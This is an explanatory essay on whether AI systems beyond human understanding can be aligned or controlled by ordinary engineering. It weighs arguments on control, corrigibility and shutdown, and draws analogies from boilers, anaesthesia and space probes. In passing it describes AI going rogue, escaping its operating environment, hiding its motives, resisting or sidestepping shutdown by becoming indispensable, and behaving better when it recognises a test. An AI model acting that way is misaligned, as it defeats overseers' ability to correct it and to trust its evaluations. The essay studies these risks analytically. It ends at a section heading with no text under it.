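# Can AI systems that exceed human understanding be aligned or controlled by ordinary engineering?

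## What is being asked, and what the words mean

AI alignment is research that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their makers or users intend. Much of this work concerns systems whose output people can still check. Researchers have also long considered a harder case, in which a system is so much more capable than its makers that they cannot follow what it does. Some writers hold that nobody could specify, test and confine such a system the way engineers do with other machines, and that trying to do so rests on a category error. Others reply that engineers have often succeeded with things they only partly understood, and see no reason why technical work should fail here.

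The two camps disagree about facts and about what words mean. "Understand", "control" and "solve" each have several meanings in this debate, and a claim can be plainly true under one meaning and false under another.

### How developers make a large model

A conventional program is a list of instructions. If a bank's software charges the wrong interest, a programmer can look for the line that computes the interest and change it. For a large AI model, engineers instead write the frame of a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so at first the network's output is noise.

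The first stage is pre-training. Developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and run it through the network. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if *p* is 0.25 and about 0.69 if *p* is 0.5. The program uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which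 continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of people who compare answers. In mathematics and coding, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many recent models have also learned to write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers then add filters and tools, release the system, watch how it performs and update it.

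So people choose the data, the frame and the scoring rule, while the weights, on which the behaviour depends, come out of the training.

"Ordinary technical means" is shorthand here for, broadly, the usual engineering cycle of specifying, building, testing, certifying, monitoring and correcting. Developers already work through most of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as alternating between post-training and tests until the model meets the desired specification. But the steps are harder to carry out than they are for a bank's software, because a developer who dislikes a model's answer has no line of code to edit. She changes the examples or the scoring, trains again, tests whether the fault has gone, and then looks for what else has changed. Tests cover only some situations, and developers have to discover how a trained system generalises, meaning how it behaves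 in situations unlike those it was trained on. The *Report* calls one consequence the "evaluation gap": results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, which makes the tests even less reliable.

### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses nearly the same definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, but excludes tasks that leave no room for superiority, such as noughts and crosses. He counts any system that crosses the threshold as superintelligent, even if more powerful machines are possible. This has some bearing on the dispute, because we may learn little about the first superintelligence from an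 argument about the most powerful mind imaginable.

No AI system yet exceeds human understanding. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that capabilities on well-defined tasks at Anthropic were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI lags behind on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed for them useful, although METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such work.

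Alignment, as defined above, depends on intention. Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, contrasts it with carrying out an instruction literally. Carlsmith imagines a developer's written specification that, read literally, tells the system to lie when it believes a terrorist is questioning it, although the writers never thought about that situation. He grants that there may be no clear answer about what they intended, but thinks the cases that matter most are clearer, because the writers would have said no at once if asked whether the system should start killing people. Misalignment also differs from misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the term "misalignment" for systems that pursue goals other than the intended ones despite good human intentions. An AI that writes malware because a criminal told it to is therefore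 a case of misuse.

Control means keeping a system within set limits and being able to correct or stop it, whatever its aims. Carlsmith notes that some researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean ensuring that an AI has no option of causing a catastrophe. A shop can control a dishonest cashier, who isn't aligned with it, by locking the till and putting a camera overhead. An honest housekeeper who is alone in a house with all the keys is aligned without being controlled. Employers usually rely on both alignment and control, as do most proposals for advanced AI.

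### What people may fail to understand

Both alignment and control need an overseer, the person or weaker AI system that judges a stronger system's work. Singh describes the general worry that overseers much less capable than the system may be unable to evaluate its reasoning or tell whether its actions are safe. "Comprehension" here can mean understanding the system's internal workings, its reasons for an action, or why its output is correct.

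Someone can drive an automatic car for forty years and get where she is going without knowing how the gearbox works. A taxi passenger may know all about gearboxes but not why the driver left the motorway one exit early, perhaps to avoid roadworks or to increase the fare. A client signing a tax return may know that his accountant wants to keep his custom and stay within the law, but not why the final figure is right.

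The most obvious gap in our understanding of trained networks is their internals. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a machine-learning system is typically opaque even to experts, who may not know what pattern it has picked up, let alone how. Interpretability research aims to close this gap by studying what a network's internal states represent and do. Müller also reports an objection from Zerilli and colleagues, who suspect that people hold machines to a double standard by demanding explanations that humans often cannot give for their own decisions. The objection has force against anyone who makes knowledge of internals a condition of trust, since patients trust surgeons without knowing how their brains work. It has less force as a general reassurance, because patients have long experience of how humans behave, and surgeons answer to colleagues, licensing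 bodies and courts. This makes it less risky to trust a surgeon without that knowledge, and it is not obvious how much of the same support would exist for a new kind of system.

A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how the remaining gaps differ. It describes something that is dark as night, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. One model immediately answered "sugar cube" and justified every line, explaining that white sugar looks dark in coffee. A second model wrote out a chain of thought, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. A reader who knows nothing about the weights can check that "coffee bean" fits each line and that the fluent defence of the sugar cube was worthless. But the reader can't tell from the correct answer whether the second model's written steps actually produced it, which is a question about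 reasons.

The reader can judge the answer to the riddle because the riddle is easy. When a task is beyond an overseer's ability, the overseer may no longer know why an output is correct. Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods intended to let overseers judge work they could not do or fully follow themselves.

### What people may demand of a machine

People also want different things from a machine they do not fully understand. Some want to predict each action it will take, while others only need to predict the outcome. Some want to verify a property, which means establishing that the machine has it. Others want only to be able to correct the machine after a failure.

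Nobody can predict the path of a particular sock through a tumble dryer, but anyone can predict that the load will be dry in about an hour. An electrician can also verify from the wiring, without knowing how the socks will move, that the heater cannot keep running above a set temperature, because a thermal fuse in its circuit melts at that temperature. If the machine starts to rattle, the owner can stop the drum by opening the door, and a mechanic can replace the broken belt even though no one foresaw its failure.

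A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. A dryer with a working fuse and a dead heater won't overheat, but it won't dry clothes either. If the door switch sticks on a working dryer, it still dries clothes, but opening the door no longer stops the drum. Meeting one demand is therefore poor evidence of meeting another. Likewise, a proof that nobody can predict a system's every action would leave open whether someone could predict its results, verify a limit on it, or switch it off.

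Verification can rest on evidence that a property usually holds, or on a guarantee, which is a proof that it holds in every case covered. The electrician's argument covers every load of washing, but only if the fuse melts at its rated temperature and nobody has bypassed it. Every guarantee depends on assumptions like these, and they can be its weak point. Theorems showing that something cannot be guaranteed also need scrutiny, because many are worst-case results. These concern the hardest instances of a problem and may have little bearing on the instances that people choose to build.

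Correction also requires that someone notice the failure, that the machine can still be stopped, and that the damage leaves people able to make repairs. Unlike a dryer, which cannot hold its door shut, a system that makes plans might be able to prevent people from stopping it. Resistance to correction or shutdown is first on Carlsmith's list of the behaviours that worry him. Grey and Segerie point out that an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, rules out learning from the mistake. Ordinary engineering relies heavily on such learning, so much of the dispute is about whether people would notice and survive the early failures.

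### What would count as success

Carlsmith builds his definition from two goals. The first is to avoid losing control of AI. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by escaping from its operating environment or misrepresenting its motives. Loss of control is the extreme case, where rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. This could happen without coordination between the systems, since many could go rogue separately. Voluntarily giving power to AI does not count as loss of control, even if it is unwise. The second goal is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as what well-directed systems could do for medicine, science or the prevention of further risks.

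On Carlsmith's account, people have solved the alignment problem if they achieve both goals while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to draw safely on those agents' main beneficial capabilities. If they build no such agents, they have avoided the problem. If they build them but can use them safely only for a narrow purpose such as mathematics, they have handled it. Carlsmith doesn't specify what motives the systems must have. Safety can come from their motives or from limits on what they can do, so both alignment and control can contribute.

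Some critics ask for more, a proof that advanced AI will remain safe forever. This standard requires a guarantee and has no time limit. The lack of a time limit would make it hard to meet even without the guarantee. If the chance of disaster were a steady 1% a year, independent from year to year, the chance of getting through a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and the chance of avoiding disaster forever would be zero. For permanent safety to be possible, the annual risk would have to shrink fast enough that its sum over all future years was finite. Engineers do not hold bridges to this standard, although a bridge collapse does not threaten the whole world.

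Carlsmith does not make permanent safety a test of success, because he thinks seeking that kind of finality is trying to "grip too hard". People who had solved the problem in his sense could ask superintelligent systems for help with the next generation, and might be told that nobody can safely go further. He admits that one developer could meet this modest definition while another's rogue system was already loose. Relying on the systems' help also requires that people can tell good advice from bad, or have other grounds for trusting the adviser. Still, evidence can bear on whether his standard has been met. A theorem that nobody can guarantee safety forever would not rule out meeting it, whereas someone who demanded permanence would not be satisfied by a year's safe use of one superintelligent system.

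The question is therefore whether people can use ordinary technical means to avoid losing control of a system, and still gain its main benefits, when it far outperforms them and they only partly understand its internals, its reasons or whether its output is correct. How much a theorem, historical case or experiment helps answer this question depends on which kind of understanding people lacked, which demand they met without it, and how far the system exceeded its overseers.

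## The claim that engineering is the wrong kind of approach

### What a category mistake is

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Holloway's *What Is a Category Mistake?* retells Ryle's best-known example. A guide shows a visitor Oxford's colleges, libraries and department buildings, and at the end the visitor asks where the university is. "University" is the name for the way the colleges and libraries belong together, so no further stop on the tour could answer the question.

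A category mistake differs from an ordinary falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* contrasts "the number two is blue" with "2 + 2 = 5". Replacing 5 with 4 corrects the sum, but no other colour would make the first sentence true.

If "controlling a superintelligence" makes no more sense than "a blue number", then it makes no sense to ask how well people could do it or to prove that they can't. Mathematicians could prove that nobody can trisect every angle with only a ruler and compass because they had first defined exactly what trisecting an angle would be. Anyone who offers a proof that superintelligence is uncontrollable has therefore granted that the concept of control applies to it. Such a proof may still matter a great deal, since it might show that known tools fall short or that nobody can guarantee success. But engineers can improve tools, and people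 often live without guarantees, while no amount of work could find the colour of a number.

An odd-sounding phrase also does not show that engineering is the wrong kind of approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* reports J. J. C. Smart's complaint that Ryle's way of telling categories apart produces too many of them. "The seat of the chair is hard" makes sense and "the seat of the table is hard" sounds wrong, but few people would conclude that chairs and tables are fundamentally different kinds of thing. A critic of AI engineering therefore has to show what goes wrong when engineers treat a superintelligence as a machine to be controlled.

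### A target that moves

Some critics say it is a category mistake, in Ryle's sense, to hope that a clever team will one day publish the solution to alignment. They argue that matching an AI's aims to human aims once and for all would require a fixed, finite list of both, and that no such list exists because people disagree, societies change their views, and learning systems change too. They conclude that alignment is a condition people have to maintain, like peace between countries or a good marriage, and that looking for its solution is like touring a university's colleges and libraries and then asking where the university is.

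These critics also borrow the idea of a "wicked problem", which the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber set out in 1973. The requirements of a wicked problem are unclear, attempts to deal with it have unintended effects, and the work has no natural end. A wicked problem can still have parts that are not wicked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, discusses a chart that separates the wicked problems of AI from "tame technical subproblems", which are difficult but probably solvable. Training models to refuse harmful requests is one of the tame ones. Mowshowitz remarks that developers are not doing especially well even there, since nobody has stopped users from tricking a system into misbehaving without making it far less useful for everyday tasks.

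The most detailed argument that alignment is a moving target is Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). He claims that alignment is not well defined, that nobody could guarantee it in general even if it were well defined, and that achieving it would not make society safe.

Großmann separates the difficulty of defining what an AI should aim at from that of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. Even a narrow aim such as removing bias involves judgement. Researchers who edited a language system's associations removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the link between "queen" and "female", so somebody had to decide which links were stereotypes. Facts can also shift. An AI might help a drug company adjust how a protein binds, which looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar binding. AI may also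 change the standard by which people judge it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". If years of talking to AI systems make people more willing to let them act independently, behaviour that once seemed out of bounds may come to seem fine.

He also warns against calling a system misaligned just because things turned out badly. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its makers would have had good reason to be pleased. If Transformers later contributed to some disaster, that AI would count as misaligned under a test based on outcomes. Großmann prefers the standard in negligence law, where an action is judged by what someone could have known at the time.

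Negligence law, though, shows that people can manage a vague and changing standard. Nobody has a complete definition of "reasonable care", and what counts as reasonable for a surgeon has changed greatly since 1900. Courts apply the standard anyway and argue over the hard cases. Doctors disagree about what health is and revise their thresholds for treatment, but they know that a patient should not bleed to death in surgery. Societies whose members disagree about values still settle many conflicts by letting adults run their own lives as long as they don't harm others. AI companies' rules for users follow roughly the same principle.

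Großmann considers two replies of this kind. The first, from Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. He finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but says that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. The second is that developers can manage conflicting objectives side by side. He answers that this requires people to go on making moral choices. Both answers seem right, but neither counts against engineering. They show that engineers cannot decide by themselves what a system is for, which is also true of engineers who build roads.

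The upkeep argument shows that it is a mistake to expect alignment to be "solved" for good. Großmann sees this expectation in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem "has been solved". But the need for upkeep doesn't make engineering the wrong approach, because ordinary engineering already includes monitoring and correction, and some of it, such as supplying clean water, never ends. The critics who compare alignment to a marriage accept this, and want researchers to find the best alignment techniques they can. Großmann likewise calls alignment an important form of risk control and says that much of the research usefully shows how models fail.

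The comparison with upkeep is also less comforting because the people doing the upkeep would be weaker than the superintelligence. A parent can bring up a ten-year-old partly because the parent is stronger and knows more, and peace tends to be steadier between countries that can each resist the other. People could keep correcting a superintelligence only if they could keep control of it.

### Control with certainty

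The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy denies that ordinary engineering could align or control AI systems that exceed human understanding. He made the argument in a preprint, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and then in a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. His premises are that partial safety is not good enough where extinction is possible, and that every way of controlling an advanced AI gives up some control or some safety. He concludes that complete control is impossible and that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI".

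Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it waits for the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order at all, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

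He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone orders an AI to disobey. If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order demanded. Either way, he says, the AI is uncontrolled. The paradox shows that no system can satisfy every order a person could give. But soldiers can't satisfy that order either, and a sergeant who gave it would confuse them without losing command of them. The order to stop contains no such paradox, and designers can limit the orders a machine accepts, as they do with the buttons in a lift.

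Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing a proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy objects that people today might find the values of this improved humanity unacceptable, in which case the AI would have to override them or turn them into somebody else. The improved humanity might even decide that it is wrong to have children. He adds that an adviser whose values matched ours would not be very useful. This argument is weak, because an adviser can share our values and still be useful by knowing more than we do, as a good accountant knows more about tax than her client. But he is right that people who hand over every decision are no longer in control, even if they like the results.

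Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and Yampolskiy says that each trades some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. But he concedes that people could give up some of a system's capability in return for some control over it, and that the result could be very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk". Choosing how much capability to give up is ordinary design work. Yampolskiy rules this out because he demands complete safety, but someone who accepts Carlsmith's more modest definition of success can reject that demand.

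Yampolskiy also considers only the hardest case, an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent, because he argues that anyone who could control it could control easier systems too. That is true, but as with other worst-case results, failure to control the hardest case would be little evidence about whether easier systems can be controlled. He says that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable, and he leaves the systems in between for future work. He expects technology to force people to face the hardest case eventually, but that is a forecast about what people will build.

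His evidence includes impossibility results from several fields, but such results can matter little in practice. According to one from cybernetics, a thermostat that responds only to errors cannot be perfect, because if it held a room at exactly the right temperature, there would be no error for it to respond to. Thermostats still keep rooms comfortable because nobody needs the temperature to be exact. Proofs that no procedure can check every AI system raise a similar question about how exact the checking needs to be.

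Yampolskiy argues that the burden of proof lies with those who think people can control advanced AI. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable ones before they spend resources on it, and that nobody has published a proof that advanced AI can be controlled. A forum post, *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable?*, makes the same point by comparing the search for a solution to inventors' centuries-long pursuit of perpetual motion. It calls on funders who have committed tens of millions of dollars to finding a solution to spend a few million on finding out whether one exists.

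That seems a reasonable use of money, but the comparison with perpetual motion goes too far. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break well-tested laws of nature, and nobody has found a comparable law that rules out controllable minds. The post itself acknowledges that control could turn out to be like flight, which also once looked impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's point that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design of mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about its difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility. Christiano adds that such a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

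Who should bear the burden of proof depends on what is being decided. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe, and anyone who wants to switch on a superintelligence should likewise give other people strong evidence of its safety first. But a chemist doesn't have to prove that a cure exists before looking for one. The lack of proof that a superintelligence can be made safe is therefore a good reason to be cautious about building one, but not to abandon the research.

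Yampolskiy's last challenge concerns malicious people. He argues that if criminals can direct an AI, it is dangerous, and if they cannot, the rest of us have lost control of it too. This overlooks systems that can tell their users apart. A car key lets the owner in and keeps most thieves out, though keys can be stolen. Großmann cites a narrower result, that if an AI cannot distinguish good users from bad ones, any advice that fully helps the good users also helps the bad ones.

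When Großmann himself calls alignment "not solvable", he means only that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended use. He grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He argues partly from training, where developers have to score a model on some stand-in for what they want. He cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of the stand-in first improved the real result and then made it worse. He also imagines an AI that has orders not to attack software and is asked to build a secure chat program. It notices a previously unknown flaw in a widely used encryption library and takes an unusual route to avoid one function. Although the AI has attacked nothing, an expert may be able to work out from the detour where the flaw is.

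Großmann accepts the reply that most applications don't need perfection, but points out that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a hundred million times a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. The acceptable failure rate depends on how bad a failure could get and whether someone could contain it. A hundred spoiled recipes a day would be a nuisance, but a system that copied itself on to other computers could turn a single failure into many.

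A different reply is "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal to combine a model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe, and a program that checks the AI against both. Großmann objects that its guarantees would hold only as far as the model of the world was accurate. That is a serious limitation in an open and changing society, though less so for a system that controls a single pump.

### Control over something much faster

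Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that meaningful human control of a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, mainly because of the gap between it and people. Aguirre defines such control as the ability to comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three reasons. First, people would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and more strategic than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think so much faster and more deeply than people that control over it would be impossible or meaningless. Third, competition between developers and the money to be made by delegating more to AI weaken whatever controls people devise.

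Aguirre's main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. A sleep that feels like eight hours to her lasts more than sixteen days for her staff. Clark (2025), who works at the AI developer Anthropic, writes in issue 435 of his newsletter *Import AI* that the staff would mean well but couldn't wait weeks for each decision, so they would find ways round her until she decided very little. He finds this quite persuasive, and thinks Aguirre's arguments are getting harder to rebut because problems that people like Aguirre predicted are now appearing in real systems.

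The slow executive couldn't approve every decision, but few executives do, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that effective control doesn't require it. People need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop what is happening. Limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed procedures can supply some of this in advance. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading to restrain programs that act far faster than any official could. The executive could likewise cap what her staff may spend without her signature. The cap might not hold, though, because a superintelligence, unlike a trading program, might try to talk people out of enforcing its limits.

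Aguirre's argument also depends partly on his definition of control. Comprehension is one of his five properties, so a system too deep for people to comprehend is uncontrollable by definition. This is the closest any of these arguments comes to a true category mistake, but it depends on how control is defined, and other writers define it differently. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension and control as separate abilities. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain control of a situation, especially when people have failed to understand the AI or to instruct it in the normal way. Under that definition, unplugging a machine counts as control even if the person who does it doesn't understand the machine.

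Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, which condenses an earlier essay by Aguirre, asks how people could control something that they can neither understand nor predict. A limit can hold without such knowledge, as the tumble dryer's fuse does. The hard part is building a limit that a system much cleverer than its designers cannot get around. Known tools may not be good enough for that.

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre allows that superintelligence might in theory be controlled through formally verified systems, which are proven to have certain properties, if developers worked with extreme care and raised the systems' capability gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. The earlier essay also says that people can engineer powerful "Tool AI" to be controllable, provided it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.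 These are objections to what companies are building and how fast. Better engineering alone would not answer them, since competing companies might not use it.

### Whether a narrower aim would be enough

Großmann also claims that alignment would not make society safe even if it worked. He cites research on predictive policing in which software sends more officers to an area, the officers observe more crime there, and the new records lead the software to send still more. This can happen even if the police accurately record what they see. Small amounts of help can also matter. An AI that answers only questions that are acceptable individually might still teach a small group of hackers enough about an unfamiliar computer system to carry out an attack they would otherwise have abandoned.

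Groups of AI systems bring further difficulties. Großmann reports an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He admits that none of the studies he cites on groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies therefore can't show that perfectly aligned agents would go wrong together, but they give developers good reason to test groups as well as individuals. His recommendations include simulating how agents interact, watching their effects after release, and preparing institutions to respond, much of which is technical work on a larger system.

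An obvious reply is that alignment only has to prevent catastrophe, not every bad effect of AI. People who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that they don't want machines to take over. Großmann answers that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, when small changes in a complex society may combine in ways nobody foresees. His answer is strongest for disasters that build up gradually through many harmless-looking uses. It is weaker for the outcome that most concerns Carlsmith, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, because developers already know to look for that. But Carlsmith's definition of losing control excludes cases where people hand over power voluntarily, which is much how Aguirre's slow executive could lose her company.

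Potham and Harms (2025) propose an aim that is narrower than human values and still covers much of this. They would train an AI to have one overriding goal, which is to keep designated people able to guide, correct and control it. This property is called corrigibility. Developers would not have to write down what a good life is, and if they made a mistake elsewhere, the AI would help them fix it. Someone would still have to choose the designated people, and a corrigible AI would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

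A sceptic may say that this only moves the problem. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits that it could overcome, and there seem to be three ways this could happen. It might truly value accepting them, but getting it to do so is the alignment problem again. Its design might make the limits impossible to evade, but no one has demonstrated such a design at that level of capability. Or it might be unable to evade them, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. The paper also suggests that a capable system might reason its own way to accepting correction, because that would preserve people's trust. The objection is partly right, but getting a system to accept limits is a smaller alignment problem and may be easier than the original one. The objection also concerns missing methods, since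 it describes clearly what success would be.

*Human Control* (2023) goes some way towards making that description exact by defining mathematically what it is for people to control an AI's shutdown. The conditions it considers include obedience, meaning that the AI stops when told to, and vigilance, meaning that the person tells it to stop whenever that is needed. Writing these conditions down showed that an obedient AI with a vigilant overseer could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because stopping it would then do so much harm that the overseer would have no reason to ask. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same problem for organisations, which may still have the authority to switch a system off but no longer have an acceptable way to run essential services without it. Controlling a system therefore includes keeping those services able to run without it,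 which people would have to arrange before they came to depend on it.

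## What earlier engineering shows about working with partial understanding

People have made many technologies work, and some of them fairly safe, before anyone could explain them. Defenders of ordinary engineering cite this as a reason for confidence about AI. The strength of that reason depends on what made those technologies manageable and whether a superintelligence would share those features.

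### Boilers, anaesthetics and drugs

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. By the time physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics, around 1850, steam engines were already draining mines and pulling trains. But in 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on American steamboats since 1816, which had killed 2,562 people.

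Thermodynamics did not stop boiler explosions. It explains how much work an engine can get out of heat, but boilers usually burst because of corroded plates, low water or stuck safety valves. In 1852 Congress required inspections, licensed engineers and pressure tests on passenger steamboats. Explosions continued, and one on the *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than a thousand people. After another killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1915.

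In the pressure test, inspectors filled a boiler with cold water and pumped it to well above the working pressure, which put the metal under more strain than it would meet in service. The test posed very little risk to the inspector because water hardly compresses and so stores little energy. A weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding.

Anaesthesia has a similar history. In October 1846 William Morton used ether on a surgical patient in Boston, and European surgeons copied him within months. Nobody knew how it worked, and researchers still disagree about how anaesthetics remove consciousness. In January 1848 a fifteen-year-old English girl, Hannah Greener, died under chloroform while having a toenail removed. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied about 600,000 anaesthetics given at ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952, and judged that anaesthesia was the main cause of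 one death per 2,680 anaesthetics. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine put the death rate at about one in 200,000 to 300,000. These studies counted deaths differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it was clearly large. Much of it came from watching patients more closely. With a pulse oximeter clipped to the patient's finger, an anaesthetist can detect low blood oxygen while there is still time to help, without knowing how the drug removes consciousness.

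Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Regulators still approve some drugs without knowing how they work, if trials show they are effective and reasonably safe. Thalidomide shows how this can go wrong. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused birth defects in about 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in late 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to the defects. Earlier tests had missed the harm because nobody had looked for it in pregnant women.

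In these cases people did not understand the internal workings, but they could eventually tell good results from bad ones. A failure also left other people alive to investigate it, and the next boiler or patient was much like the last. Inspection did not change how a boiler behaved, whereas some AI models now behave better when they recognise a test. The cases show that engineers can make a thing tolerably safe without first understanding its internals. They are much weaker evidence about a system whose output people can't judge, or whose first serious failure might leave nobody alive to investigate it.

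### Reactors, space probes and computer security

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draw less comforting comparisons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They liken aligning a superintelligence to running a nuclear reactor, launching a space probe and securing a computer.

Chernobyl's designers understood their reactor far better than Morton understood ether, but its emergency shutdown system still helped cause the disaster. On 26 April 1986, operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods moved into the core to stop the reaction, but the rods' graphite tips briefly sped it up, and the reactor exploded seconds later. Engineers at another Soviet plant had seen this effect in 1983, yet the organisation in charge had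 not changed Chernobyl's rods or properly warned its operators. The overall record of reactors is mixed. Engineers later modified the remaining reactors of the same type, several of which ran for decades, and nuclear power as a whole has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal.

Space probes are hard to correct because nobody can go and repair them. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes how NASA lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Its designers had made it possible to change the lander's software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not send a correction.

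NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly and had experience with earlier probes, as Yudkowsky points out, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in space.

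Other missions give more reason for hope. Viking 1 had worked for six years on a mission NASA had planned for 90 days. In 2024 engineers revived Voyager 1, launched in 1977 and by then about 24 billion kilometres away, by moving some of its code off a broken memory chip. *Written in Blood*, an article on reliability, calculates that a rocket with a thousand essential parts, each 99% reliable, would reach orbit once in about 23,000 tries. Yet the Saturn V moon rocket had about a million parts and, by the article's count, succeeded on all 13 of its launches. If every part had been essential, each would have needed to fail less than about once in ten million flights to give even a 90% chance of success. Backups made the task easier, and NASA test-fired the complete first stage on the ground. The builders of the rival Soviet rocket, the N1, never test-fired its complete first stage, and all four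 of its launches failed.

In computer security, attackers deliberately look for faults. Suppose that one input in 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, makes a program reveal its passwords. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would need nearly 600 years to try that many. An attacker who reads the code might find the right one in an afternoon. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers, partly by sending one program more text than it had reserved memory for. Three decades later, Microsoft reported that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were still memory-handling errors.

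The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, argues that methods of attack develop faster than defences, and that reacting late becomes fatal once a successful attack could destroy humanity. People still bank online because banks fix flaws as they find them, restrict what each program can access, and refund many of the victims. This works because the losses are small enough to repair. A misaligned superintelligence would already have access to the systems it attacked, and the defenders might be relying on it to find the flaws.

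### What testing can certify

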